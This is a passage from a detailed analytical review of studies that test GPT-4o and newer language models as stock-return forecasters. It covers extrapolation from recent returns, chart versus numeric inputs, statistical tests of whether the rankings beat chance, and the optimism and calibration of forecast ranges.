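Markus' Academy interprets the result as a generic tendency to extrapolate. A simpler possibility is that the model may have sorted the stocks by the last column because of its position, not because it held the latest week. The prompt's wording suggests that the columns were in date order, which would put the latest week last in each row. Listing the weeks in reverse order would have helped separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

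The researchers tested whether GPT-4o relied on recent returns only because it had so little other data. They added trading data, including each stock's market value, its highest and lowest prices over the past year, its trading volume and its beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market. They also tried business data, including revenue, profit margins, debt and the ratio of price to earnings. The coefficient on the latest week's return was 37.45 with the trading data, 36.23 with the business data and 36.73 with both, so that return mattered almost as much as it did without the extra data.

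But the older returns gained a lot of influence. With both sets of data in the prompt, the coefficients on the eleven older weeks add up to about 42, compared with 13 in the original test. The latest week's share of the total weight dropped from 74% to 47%. Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that extrapolation persisted, but the extra data made the model respond more to past returns overall and spread that response over more weeks. They report this test only for raw returns, so it is unclear how closely the rankings still followed last week's order.

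A longer table had a similar effect. When the researchers supplied 24 weeks of returns, the coefficient on the latest week fell to 33.69, and the one on the week before rose from 2.94 to 9.66. λ₂ rose from 0.07 to 0.27, about the same as for people. Both tables contained the same returns for the latest twelve weeks, so the model's weights evidently depended on how much other material was in the prompt. GPT-4o nearly copied last week's order when given one small table, but it may not do so with the larger files an investor might upload.

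### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since released several generations of more capable models. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks, but neither repeated the contests.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, used the closer task of the two. They gave Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters are public, twelve months of anonymous returns for companies in the S&P 500 and asked it to forecast the next month's return. A return one percentage point higher in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. The coefficients on all twelve months were positive, and they were smaller for older months. The same pattern therefore also appears in a different company's model, with monthly data and a numerical forecast instead of a ranking.

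In *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on Chinese stocks. Each month the models received nine characteristics of each stock, such as valuation, volatility and performance over the past year, and scored how desirable it was for the next month. They fitted a weighted sum of the nine characteristics to each model's earlier rankings, then compared the ranking it produced with the model's own in later months. Among the 50 or so large companies in the main test, the average rank correlation between the two was between 0.92 and 0.98.

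A simple rule therefore also reproduces these models' rankings very closely, but it uses more than one characteristic. When Wu and colleagues used only the best single characteristic, the correlation fell to between 0.70 and 0.81. The models were also fairly consistent when given the same table again, with average rank correlations between runs of 0.89 for the least consistent model and 0.99 for GPT-6 Astra.

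The design gives little evidence about whether these models would extrapolate from a plain table of returns. It labeled the latest month's performance "reversal" and gave higher values to stocks that had done badly. A model that gave this column a positive weight could have been following the label rather than predicting what happens after a good month.

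## Price charts in place of numbers

Investors often see a stock's past as a price chart on a website or app, not as a table of weekly returns, so Chen and colleagues reran the contests with charts. GPT-4o still favoured recent winners, but far less strongly than when it was given numbers.

### Ten charts per contest

For each contest, GPT-4o received ten images, each a candlestick chart of one stock's daily prices over the past 12 weeks, or about 60 trading days. A candlestick chart shows each day as a vertical bar. The thick part runs from the opening price to the closing price, and thin lines extend to the day's high and low. The bars were green for days when the price rose and red for days when it fell. The researchers rescaled every stock to start at 100, so that a $900 share and a $9 share could be compared. They then asked the model to rank the ten stocks by their return in the following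 week.

Chen and colleagues again fitted the lag equation to see which weeks mattered. The table compares the results with those for people and for GPT-4o's rankings from numbers.

| | GPT-4o, table of returns | GPT-4o, 12-week charts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on latest week | 38.84 | 6.29 | 12.62 |
| Coefficient on week before | 2.94 | 5.00 | 2.31 |
| Coefficient on week before that | 1.92 | 3.73 | 2.18 |
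| Sum of all twelve coefficients | 52.2 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
| Latest week's share of the sum | 74% | 20% | 41% |
| Variation explained | 35.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

When GPT-4o saw charts, an extra ten percentage points of return in the latest week raised a stock's rank by about 0.6 places, compared with 3.9 places when it saw numbers. The effect with charts is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, since the coefficient is 11.62 times its standard error. Older weeks had more influence than they did with numbers, and their influence faded gradually.

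The change is large enough to reverse some rankings. In the previous section's example, one stock had a good week after eleven weeks of losses, and the other had a bad week after eleven weeks of gains. GPT-4o's weights from the table favoured the first stock. Its weights from the charts put the second about 0.7 places above the first, because eleven weeks of gains outweigh one bad week.

Longer charts made little difference. With 24 weeks of prices, the coefficient on the latest week was 6.36, and past returns explained 3.1% of the variation in the rankings.

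When the model saw price charts instead of numbers, its rankings almost stopped agreeing with people's. A stock that people ranked one place higher was on average 0.05 places higher in the model's chart-based ranking, compared with 0.28 places when the model saw numbers. Among stocks with the same past returns, the chart-based difference was 0.02 places. The model's total response to past returns was almost exactly as large as people's, but past returns explained so little of either ranking that the two rankings had little in common.

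### Different weights or poor reading

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o also tends to extrapolate from images. They suggest that the coefficients are smaller because weekly returns are hard to infer from daily candlesticks. The model may instead read the charts well enough but give more weight to the whole trend when it is visible.

Random reading errors alone can't explain the results. If they affected every week equally, they would shrink all the coefficients in the same proportion. The coefficient on the latest week fell to about a sixth of its former size, so the coefficient on the week before should have fallen from 2.94 to about 0.5, but it rose to 5.00.

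A change in weights can't be the whole explanation either. If the model had read all ten charts accurately and ranked the stocks by their total gain over 12 weeks, past returns should have explained about a third of the ranking, roughly as much as when it nearly copied last week's order from the table. They explained 2.4%. The rest might come from reading errors, from features that weekly returns leave out, such as how much the price swung within each day, or from the order in which the model received the images.

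Misreading the chart could produce both results. The model may detect that a line has been rising lately but be unable to pick out the last five candles from about sixty. Returns from neighbouring weeks would then blur together, and the weights would look more even without reflecting any judgement about how much older weeks should count.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking GPT-4o to report each stock's latest weekly return from the same charts. If its answers were accurate but its rankings still gave that week so little weight, misreading the charts would not be the cause. Giving it the daily prices as text would show whether the image matters, and having it rank the same charts several times would show how much of the ranking is random. Chen and colleagues report none of these tests, but other researchers have studied how well models read charts in general.

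### How accurately models read charts

GPT-4o's accuracy depends heavily on the type of chart. In *ChartAgent* (2025), the model answered 39% of questions correctly on ChartBench, where 26 of the 42 kinds of chart have no values printed on them. It scored 54% on line charts and 78% on candlestick charts, its best type. This suggests that candlestick charts are not especially hard for the model to read.

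Results were less favourable on financial charts from company presentations. *FinChart-Bench* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 such charts with 7,016 questions. GPT-4o got 94% of the true-or-false questions right and 78% of the multiple-choice ones, but only 58% of those that required a number. The best model on numerical questions, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 64%. Leading models did fairly well when the chart printed a value next to each bar or point, and poorly when they had to estimate values from the axis. The contest charts are of the harder kind, because a candle's value can only be read from its height.

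These scores may exaggerate the problem for a ranking task. Shu and colleagues counted a numerical answer as correct only if it matched exactly, so reading 104 as 105 would be an error even though it would rarely change the order of ten stocks. Many questions also required calculations, and a model can read a chart correctly but get the arithmetic wrong. But the contest required GPT-4o to compare ten images at once, while both tests asked about one chart at a time.

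### Following the trend and missing the detail

Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, tested more directly what models take from a stock chart. Real price histories are poorly suited to this because the patterns chart analysts look for tend to occur at the end of a trend. For example, a breakout, in which the price leaves its recent range, usually follows a rise or a fall. A model that only follows the slope can therefore give almost the same answers as one that recognises the pattern. Wang proved that when trend and pattern are closely enough linked, no test based only on answers to such charts can reliably distinguish the two kinds of model. The contest charts have the same problem.

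Wang solved this problem by controlling both the charts and the outcomes. The main test used 60-period candlestick charts, about as long as those in the contests, with prices rescaled to start at 100. In one part, Wang paired each chart with both a rise and a fall, so the only correct forecast was a 50% chance of each. GPT-4o's forecasts followed the past trend anyway. The average probability it gave to a rise was 14.5 percentage points higher for the fifth of charts with the strongest past gains than for the fifth with the weakest. The gap was 13.3 points for the newer GPT-5.3 and as high as 32.2 points for a small open model.

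Wang also made pairs of charts that differed only in a detail that matters to chart analysts. In one chart, for example, the price might close above its recent range on heavy trading, which analysts read as a sign of further gains. In the other, the price fell back into the range on light trading. A model that interprets the pattern as analysts do should give the first chart a higher probability of a rise. GPT-4o's probabilities differed in the expected direction in 45% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is slightly worse than guessing. A model trained for the task scored 91%, so the charts contained the information needed.

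The open models usually failed to respond to the detail, giving both charts exactly the same probability. The commercial models, including GPT-4o, changed their forecasts more often but tended to move them in the wrong direction. Wang traces this to the most common pattern in the test, a rise on light trading, which analysts treat as a warning. The models raised their forecasts because the price had gone up, apparently interpreting the last move as a simple trend. That isn't necessarily a forecasting mistake, since Wang does not claim that the analysts' rules make money.

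These results fit the idea that GPT-4o responds mainly to the general direction of a chart and much less to its details. They also suggest that the number of images matters. In Wang's test, GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.40 with the past trend, while in the contests its rankings had a correlation of only about 0.15 with all twelve weekly returns together. The tasks differ in other ways, but comparing ten charts is probably harder than judging one. Imprecise reading therefore seems to be at least part of the reason for the more even weights in the contests, although nobody has tested this on the contest charts.

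### Price lines and return bars

The chart contests switched GPT-4o from text to images, from weekly to daily data, and from returns to prices, all at the same time. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used images throughout and varied only whether they showed prices or returns.

The researchers randomly chose 500 stock-months, each a combination of a stock and a month. For each one, they drew the previous 12 months as either a line chart of the price or a bar chart of monthly returns. They then asked GPT-4o for either the price at the end of the next month or the return over that month, which gave four combinations of chart and question. To compare the answers, they converted price forecasts into returns and subtracted the average past return in the chart.

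GPT-4o's forecasts were below the average past return when it was given charts of price lines and above it when it was given charts of return bars. Return bars led to forecasts 1.76 percentage points a month higher than price lines did, a difference that would compound to about 23% over a year. The estimate is 10.47 times its standard error. The form of the question had little discernible effect.

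People react to the same choice in the opposite way. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) found in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* that people's forecasts were 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points a month lower when they saw return bars than when they saw price lines. People also gave forecasts 1.1 to 2.4 points higher when asked for a return than when asked for a price.

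The evidence on chart types comes from two laboratory experiments at the University of Mannheim, with 179 and 169 participants, described in a 2016 draft by Glaser and colleagues. Each participant saw 10 or 20 charts of simulated monthly returns, half tending upward and half downward. The first experiment paid participants a fixed €4. The second paid €21 for an accurate forecast and €6 otherwise, but the effects of the charts and questions remained. A third experiment tested only the form of the question, on 212 finance professionals with an average of 23 years' experience. Their forecasts of the German stock index were also higher when the question asked for a return.

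People also used different parts of the past depending on the type of chart. Participants who saw price lines extrapolated only from the most recent months, while those who saw return bars and forecast a return used the whole year. GPT-4o did roughly the reverse in the contests, relying on the latest week when it had a table of returns and on many weeks when it had price charts. The comparison is loose because the contests used a table instead of return bars and candlesticks instead of lines.

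Differences between the charts could also explain part of the contrast between people and GPT-4o. The Mannheim charts were simulated and balanced between rising and falling assets, while Chen and colleagues used real stocks, which had usually risen. Nobody has reported showing people and the model the same charts. The experiment is still a reason for caution, because an investor could get a much more optimistic forecast from GPT-4o by uploading a different picture of the same data. A ranking would be less affected if all ten forecasts rose together.

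### Whether forecasts from charts come true

Chen and colleagues report no test of whether the chart-based rankings predicted returns, either in their September 2024 draft or in their December 2025 version. Their tests of future returns use only the rankings based on numbers.

In a rough estimate from the published coefficients, the part of the chart-based rankings that followed past returns contributed about -0.003 to the correlation between the rankings and the next week's returns, which is practically zero. The charts led the model to give more weight to returns from two to four weeks back, which tended to reverse in this sample, but its overall response to past returns was too weak to matter. The estimate assumes that weekly returns are independent and equally variable. It also leaves out the other 97.6% of the variation in the rankings, which could have made the forecasts better or worse.

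Other studies have compared forecasts from charts with actual prices. In *VISTA*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2025) gave models a line chart along with the past prices as text. They report improvements of up to 89.83% over standard methods, which included giving a model only the text. This suggests that a chart can add something to the numbers, but 89.83% is the best case, and the task was to predict price levels. Someone who repeats today's price will usually be close to tomorrow's without knowing which stocks will do better.

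Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, used a task closer to the contests. They gave seven models a daily and a weekly candlestick chart for each stock and asked them to predict its return over the next 30 trading days. The test ran from January 2023 to January 2025 and mostly covered large Chinese companies. GPT-4o predicted the direction correctly in 49.4% of 4,775 cases, while always predicting a fall would have been right in 52.0%. The researchers also tested two of the models on American stocks. In seven of the nine results across both markets, the model did worse than always giving the more common answer.

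GPT-4o did no better at ranking the stocks. The average rank correlation between its forecasts and actual returns was -0.02, indistinguishable from zero. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that Hu and colleagues trained on numerical data, reached 0.04. They argue that charts have an advantage over tables, but they did not give the chat models the same data as numbers, so their results can't show that the images helped.

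How far ahead the models were asked to forecast also made little difference to their answers. Hu and colleagues report that almost all the forecasts correlated more strongly with returns over the next five days than over the 30 days they had asked about. The difference was small in their example, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.047 at five days and 0.042 at 30.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, an average rank correlation of 0.077 on American stocks. Judging by the published figures, this is an average over 17 dates and about 2.9 times its standard error. That would be fairly good evidence from a single test, but it is weaker here because this was the best of nine results. Each chart showed the stock's ticker symbol and the date, and Google released the model after the test period ended, so Gemini may have learned during training how some of these stocks went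 on to perform. Hu and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing two versions of GPT-4o and found no sign of it, but they did not report the same check for Gemini.

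## Do the rankings beat chance?

GPT-4o's rankings from the tables of returns did no better than random ones. Over the 1,283 contests, the stocks it ranked high and the stocks it ranked low earned about the same in the following week. Chen and colleagues describe the rankings as "negatively associated with future performance", but the evidence for that depends on how they set up the test.

### What a random ranking scores

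The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation. For each stock, take the difference d between its forecast rank and its actual rank, square it, and add up the squares. With ten stocks:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 165

The sum is 0 for a perfect ranking and 330 for an exactly reversed one. It averages 165 for random rankings, so their expected score is 0. Finance researchers also call this measure the rank information coefficient, or Rank IC. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) describes it as the standard metric for models that forecast stock returns.

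Squaring the differences makes large misses lower the rank correlation much more than small ones. A ranking that gets eight of the ten stocks exactly right but swaps the best and the worst has a correlation of only 0.02. One that swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on gets no stock exactly right but has a correlation of 0.94.

A random ranking places a stock 3.3 places from its actual rank on average. Its rank correlation with the actual ranking has a standard deviation of 1/3, so about one random ranking in six has a correlation above 0.33.

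### Why the contests share their luck

If the 1,283 contests were independent, luck would typically move the average rank correlation by about 0.009 (its standard error, 1/3 ÷ √1,283). An average above 0.018, about twice that, would be hard to attribute to luck.

GPT-4o came close to copying the previous week's order in every contest, so its results in the same week tend to be good or bad together, depending on whether recent winners across the market keep rising or fall back. A forecaster who drew a new random order for each contest would have independent results, even if all the stocks rose and fell together. The contests also shared companies, since the sample contains only 200 different stocks.

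There were about 13 contests in each of 97 weeks. If all the contests in a week always had the same result, there would be only 97 independent results, and the standard error would rise to about 0.034. The actual standard error is somewhere between this value and the one for fully independent contests, and the table shows how much the difference matters.

| Correlation between results in the same week | Standard error of the average | Average needed to rule out luck at the 5% level | True average that the test would detect 80% of the time |
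|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.095 |

Realistic levels of skill are near the top of this table. In *RICE-Alpha* (2026), specialised stock-forecasting systems had average rank correlations from about zero to 0.04. An equation fitted to the contest returns themselves reached only about 0.05.

Researchers account for shared luck by clustering their standard errors. They divide the observations into groups, let the errors within a group be related in any way, and treat only separate groups as independent evidence. Clustering by contest accounts for news that affects a whole industry and for ten stocks competing for the same ten places. Clustering by stock accounts for a company that appears week after week during a long run of good or bad news. Clustering by week accounts for events that affect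 many contests at once.

Chen and colleagues clustered standard errors by contest when they estimated how past returns relate to forecasts and to later returns. They report that their conclusions also hold when they cluster by stock and week. Clustering by week matters most for judging predictive skill, because clustering by contest alone counts 13 contests that share the same week's luck as 13 independent pieces of evidence.

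Other researchers also count dates as observations. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tests return rankings based on company filings, counts dates rather than individual filings. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) count months in *FinCutBench*, which tests how well newer models rank 30 named assets. This method is safer, but it can leave very little data. For three of the four *FinCutBench* models, the later of the two periods compared had only three months. The score of a random ranking of 30 assets has a standard deviation of 0.19, so a three-month average would typically be off by 0.11 through luck.

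### How a Fama-MacBeth regression works

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a Fama-MacBeth regression and did not report its average rank correlation. The regression, which Da and colleagues had also applied to the human rankings, measures success in returns.

For each week, the method fits a straight line relating the return of every stock in that week's contests over the following week to GPT-4o's rank for the stock. The slope is the extra return that goes with a rank one place higher. The method then averages the slopes across weeks. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of weeks. The average divided by its standard error is the t-statistic, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to luck alone.

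Suppose the slopes in four weeks were 3, -5, 1 and -3. They average -1, but their standard deviation is about 3.7, so the standard error is 1.8 and the t-statistic is -0.5. The forecaster's high-ranked stocks did worse on average, but these four weeks are not evidence of a lasting pattern.

A fall in the whole market lowers the line without changing its slope. A week in which recent winners do badly in every industry changes the slope a lot, but that week contributes only one slope. The method therefore accounts for most of the luck that stocks share.

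This test has a weakness because it compares stocks from different contests. If biotech shares jump while airlines fall, the biotech stock that GPT-4o ranked last may beat the airline it ranked first, even if both rankings were perfect. This adds noise, but it should not favour high or low ranks, because every contest has the same average rank. Subtracting each contest's average return first would have made the test more precise.

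The published description is also unclear about whether the researchers fitted one line per week or one per trading day. The 58,056 observations amount to about five daily returns for each of 11,600 combinations of stock and week. The average slope should be almost the same either way.

### The results for GPT-4o

The table shows the change in daily return, in basis points, associated with a rank one place higher. The t-statistics are in brackets. The controls are seven company characteristics that predicted returns in earlier research, including size, profitability, trading volume and the largest daily gain in the past month.

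| Input and part of the ranking | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, whole ranking | -0.12 (-0.35) | -0.41 (-1.15) |
| 12 weeks, part predicted by past returns | -0.38 (-0.76) | -1.08 (-1.92) |
| 12 weeks, residual | 0.11 (0.18) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| 24 weeks, whole ranking | -0.50 (-1.40) | -0.78 (-2.05) |
| 24 weeks, part predicted by past returns | -0.69 (-1.25) | -1.34 (-2.20) |
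| 24 weeks, residual | -0.67 (-1.35) | -0.67 (-1.18) |

The top-left estimate is the simplest test of the main rankings, and is about a twentieth of the corresponding estimate for people. First and last place are nine places apart, so it implies that the stocks GPT-4o ranked first trailed those it ranked last by about 1 basis point a day, or 0.05% over the week. With a t-statistic of -0.35, this difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

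The slope varied widely from week to week. The standard error implies that in a typical week it was about 3.4 basis points from its average, enough to put the top-ranked stocks about 1.5 percentage points ahead of or behind the bottom-ranked ones over the week. These gains and losses almost cancelled out over the 97 weeks, as expected for a forecaster without skill.

The other three estimates for the whole ranking imply that top-ranked stocks trailed bottom-ranked ones by about 4 to 7 basis points a day. Only one, with 24 weeks of returns and controls, is statistically significant at the 5% level.

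Without the controls, the regression measures what an investor would have earned by following the ranking. Adding them changes this to a test of whether the ranking helps predict returns among stocks that are alike in size, profitability and so on. One control, the largest daily gain in the past month, also overlaps with the returns given to GPT-4o, because a stock that jumped last week will usually score high on both. The controls also reduced the number of observations by 14%, since some companies lacked the necessary data. The drop from -0.12 to -0.41 may come from any of these changes.

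The 24-week rankings may have done worse because GPT-4o gave more weight to the second most recent week when given the longer table, and returns from that week tended to reverse in this sample. But a rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the changed weights explain only about a fifth of the gap between -0.12 and -0.50, and the rest could easily be noise.

None of the four estimates for the whole ranking is positive, so there is no sign that GPT-4o could pick the better stocks. The evidence that it picked the worse ones is much weaker. That evidence is strongest for the 24-week rankings, a variation on the main experiment, and falls below the usual significance threshold without the controls.

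### What the split can and cannot show

Chen and colleagues also split GPT-4o's ranks into a part predicted by past returns and a residual. The formula, which gives older returns less weight, is the one Da and colleagues used to split the human scores. If extrapolation made the ranks worse while some other ability improved them, the predicted part should have a negative coefficient and the residual a positive one. The 12-week estimates have those signs, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the extrapolative part of the forecasts is the most harmful.

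The residual does not isolate another ability, though, because the formula uses the size of past returns, while GPT-4o mainly followed their order. Size explained 35% of the variation in its ranks and order explained 84%, so order accounts for at least three-quarters of what the formula leaves unexplained. A residual near zero is therefore very little evidence about whether GPT-4o used anything else in the table.

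The predicted part has a different problem because it reflects differences between industries, which GPT-4o never compared. If all airline stocks rose 5% last week and all restaurant stocks fell 2%, the formula would give the airlines predicted ranks more than two places higher on average, while GPT-4o's own ranks would average 5.5 in both contests. The negative coefficient may therefore partly reflect industries that rose one week and lagged the next, rather than the model's choices. Da and colleagues avoided this in their version of the test by subtracting each contest's average from the past returns before making the split.

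### Why copying last week's order is close to guessing

A separate regression shows why the main rankings performed like random ones. Chen and colleagues used stocks' past ranks to predict their actual ranks the following week. The coefficient on last week's rank was -0.02, with a t-statistic of -1.49. So if last week's best and worst stocks had the same earlier ranks, the best finished about 0.2 places below the worst on average.

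Copying last week's order exactly would have given an average rank correlation of about -0.02. This corresponds to ordering 49.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and missing each stock's rank by an average of 3.33 places instead of 3.30. GPT-4o's ranks moved by 0.91 places for each place in last week's order, so its expected result is almost identical. Following last week's order made the rankings only slightly worse because short-term reversal was so weak among these stocks. With strong reversal, the same rankings would have done clearly worse than chance.

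The near-chance results expose a limit of the contest format, though they don't justify the extrapolation. An entrant has to rank the ten stocks even if they all look equally promising. A model that expected last week's winner to do far better would submit the same list as a model that only used last week's return to break a tie.

GPT-4o could have expressed such doubt by stating low confidence, but its stated confidence averaged 0.73. If confidence meant the share of stock pairs ranked in the right order, the rankings should have had a rank correlation of about 0.64.

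### How much skill the test could have missed

The main test found no evidence of skill, but it doesn't rule skill out. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between first and last place runs from about -7 to 5 basis points a day. The upper end would be worth about 12% a year before trading costs, enough to matter to many fund managers.

Adjusted for the spread of ranks and returns, the main result is a correlation of about -0.004, with a standard error of 0.012. This standard error lies between the values in the first two rows of the earlier table, so shared luck seems to have been fairly mild. The 95% confidence interval, about -0.03 to 0.02, excludes correlations as high as those of the best system in *RICE-Alpha* (0.036 in one market and 0.040 in another), but not the smaller correlations of some competing systems.

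The wrong-way results may be luck, because a study that runs many tests can find patterns by chance. Two of the twelve estimates in the main table pass the 5% threshold. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one passing. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. The Holm correction, a common remedy for running many tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It raises the p-value of the strongest result here from about 0.03 to roughly 0.35.

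That correction is somewhat too strict, since the twelve tests overlap heavily and the researchers had reason to expect a negative sign. But the two significant results come from the same 24-week rankings of the same stocks, with the same controls, so they are not separate confirmations.

Wu and colleagues planned for this problem in their study of newer OpenAI models on Chinese stocks. Each month for 72 months, they simulated buying the 20% of stocks that a model scored highest. The portfolios grew by an average of 6% to 11% a year. Growth alone is not evidence of skill, so the researchers compared each portfolio with one chosen by a simple weighted rule that imitated the model's preferences. None of the twelve differences in the main analysis was statistically significant after the Holm correction. In further tests with higher trading costs and different statistical settings, three results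 significantly favoured one of the simple rules when the researchers corrected for twelve tests at a time, but none did when they corrected for all 144.

### Trading costs and betting against the model

An average across all ten places can also differ from what an investor would earn, because most investors would buy only the top stocks. *Quant-Arena* (2026) found almost no relationship between average rank correlation and profit across 38 runs in which current models developed trading strategies (a correlation of 0.09). One run of GLM had a rank correlation of 0.046 but lost 7.8% a year, while a run of Claude Opus had a rank correlation of -0.002 and gained 4.4%. The portfolios held only the 75 highest-ranked stocks, and for most models returns fell towards the very top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues do not report returns for each place, so the stocks that GPT-4o ranked first could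 have done better or worse than the straight line suggests.

Trading on such rankings would also be expensive, with no expected gain to offset the cost. Da and colleagues estimated that their strategy based on human rankings would cost 1.7 basis points a day, assuming that half the portfolio changed each week. A portfolio based on GPT-4o's top and bottom fifths would replace nearly 80% of its holdings each week, because one week's order of returns barely predicts the next week's. At the same cost per trade, that comes to about 2.7 basis points a day, or 7% a year.

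Betting against GPT-4o would not have made money either, at least with its main rankings. The top and bottom fifths are eight places apart on average, so buying the stocks it ranked lowest and shorting those it ranked highest would have earned about 1 basis point a day before costs and lost money after them. Reversing the 24-week rankings would have earned about 4 basis points before costs and 1.3 after them, not counting the fee for borrowing shares. The estimate with controls suggests a higher return, about 6 basis points before costs, but an investor would also have to balance the portfolio on all seven characteristics to earn it, which would require more trading.

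A strategy would need a slope of about 0.34 basis points per place, equal to one standard error in the main test, to break even in either direction. A study of this length would detect a slope that small only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 15 years of weekly contests.

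## Forecasting the size and range of the next return

A ranking doesn't show how large a forecaster expects returns to be or how certain the forecaster is. Adding five percentage points to every forecast leaves the order unchanged, so a realistic forecaster and an overly optimistic one can submit the same list. A stock can also hold the same place on the list whether the forecaster thinks it will almost certainly gain 2% or that anything from a 20% loss to a 25% gain is plausible.

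Three numbers per stock are enough to detect both errors. The first is the expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The other two are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The actual return should fall below the 10th percentile one time in ten and above the 90th one time in ten, which leaves an 80% range between them. Over many forecasts, a forecaster is too optimistic if its expected returns are higher on average than the actual returns, and too sure if clearly fewer than 80% of the actual returns fall inside its ranges. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

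### The experiment

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for these three numbers. They drew 50 months at random from 1926 to 2023 and picked ten stocks for each month, one from each tenth of the market by company size. For each of the 500 stock-months, the model received five to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed "financial asset" and forecast the following month's return. The researchers chose long histories so the data would include extreme months. Fifteen answers were unusable, which left 485.

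The natural benchmark is a simple summary of the same table, with the average past return as the expected return and the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns as the range.

| | GPT-4o | Summary of past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected return | 2.00% | 1.38% |
| Average 10th percentile | -10.83% | -10.70% |
| Average 90th percentile | 10.29% | 14.11% |
| Outcomes below the range | 11.4% | 11.4% |
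| Outcomes inside the range | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Outcomes above the range | 19.3% | 10.6% |

### Too optimistic on average

GPT-4o's forecasts averaged about 2% a month, roughly 0.6 points above the historical mean of 1.38%. This gap is far too large to attribute to luck. A steady 2% a month compounds to about 27% a year, compared with 18% for 1.38% a month.

The stocks actually returned 1.12% on average in the following month. That is even further below the forecasts, but the evidence for this gap is weaker (p = 0.11). Monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 11%, so even an average over 485 stocks is uncertain by about half a percentage point. The ten stocks from each month also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the average less certain. In their 2024 draft, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 stock-months and found that forecasts were also significantly above actual returns.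 They later cut the sample so they could run a wider variety of tests.

Only three of the 485 forecasts were negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned in training that expected returns should not be below zero, and that this explains part of the optimism. That can't explain much of the optimism, because few stocks had a negative historical mean, and only 5% had one below 0.25%. The median forecast was 2.12%, compared with a median historical mean of 1.29%, so the model was also too optimistic about ordinary stocks.

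GPT-4o forecast higher returns for stocks with higher historical means, but each extra percentage point in the mean came with less than one extra point in the forecast. This is sensible, because luck alone can shift a ten-year average of monthly returns by about one point, so a careful statistician would pull all the forecasts towards a common value. But GPT-4o's forecasts varied more from stock to stock than the historical means did, so more than two-fifths of the variation in the forecasts must have come from something other than the mean, possibly recent returns.

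When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.11%, a rate that would turn $1 into about $126 over that period. The model may sometimes have given a yearly figure by mistake, but Chen and colleagues report only the average and interpret it as further optimism. The level of the forecasts also depends on how the data are presented, since GPT-4o forecast returns below the historical mean when it saw price lines.

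### Why the upper bound failed

The lower bound was nearly right, but the upper bound was 3.8 points below the historical 90th percentile, and almost twice as many outcomes exceeded it as should have. GPT-4o therefore overestimated the average return and underestimated large gains.

Chen and colleagues attribute the second error to skewness, which means that one tail of a distribution is longer than the other. A stock can't lose more than 100%, but it can gain 200% or more, so the returns of individual stocks usually have a longer upper tail. In this sample, the median return in the following month was zero, but one return in twenty was below -15.7% and one in twenty was above 19.8%. A forecaster who assumes that gains and losses are spread equally around the middle will set the upper bound too low.

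Neglecting skewness seems to be only part of the problem. On average, GPT-4o put its lower bound 12.8 points below its expected return but its upper bound only 8.3 points above. An upper bound 12.8 points above the expected return would have averaged 14.8%, slightly higher than the historical one. Instead, the two average bounds are almost equally far from zero, as if they were set using a typical move of 10% or 11% in either direction and the expected return was chosen separately. These are averages over many stocks, so they can't show how the model produced any single range.

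The three answers are also hard to reconcile. The midpoint of the average range is -0.3%, so the expected return could be 2% only if gains above the upper bound were large or frequent enough to pull up the average. Yet the model assigned such gains a probability of just 10%.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for ranges at confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 98%. It correctly widened its ranges as the level rose, but they remained narrower than the historical ones. The gap was larger at the higher levels, where rare large gains matter most.

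### How people compare

Company finance chiefs did much worse on a similar question. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. They reduced their lower bounds when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods. McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a summary for finance students, gives a figure of 14.5% for the executives' ranges, compared with an actual spread of 42.2% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of market returns.

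GPT-4o's 69% and the executives' 36% come from different forecasting tasks, so the gap does not mean that GPT-4o is twice as good at judging risk. GPT-4o forecast single stocks a month ahead, while the executives forecast the S&P 500 a year ahead, according to *Corporate Executives Hugely Overconfident*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. An index averages hundreds of companies, so a surprise at one company has little effect on it, and a sensible range for an index differs in width and shape from one for a single stock.

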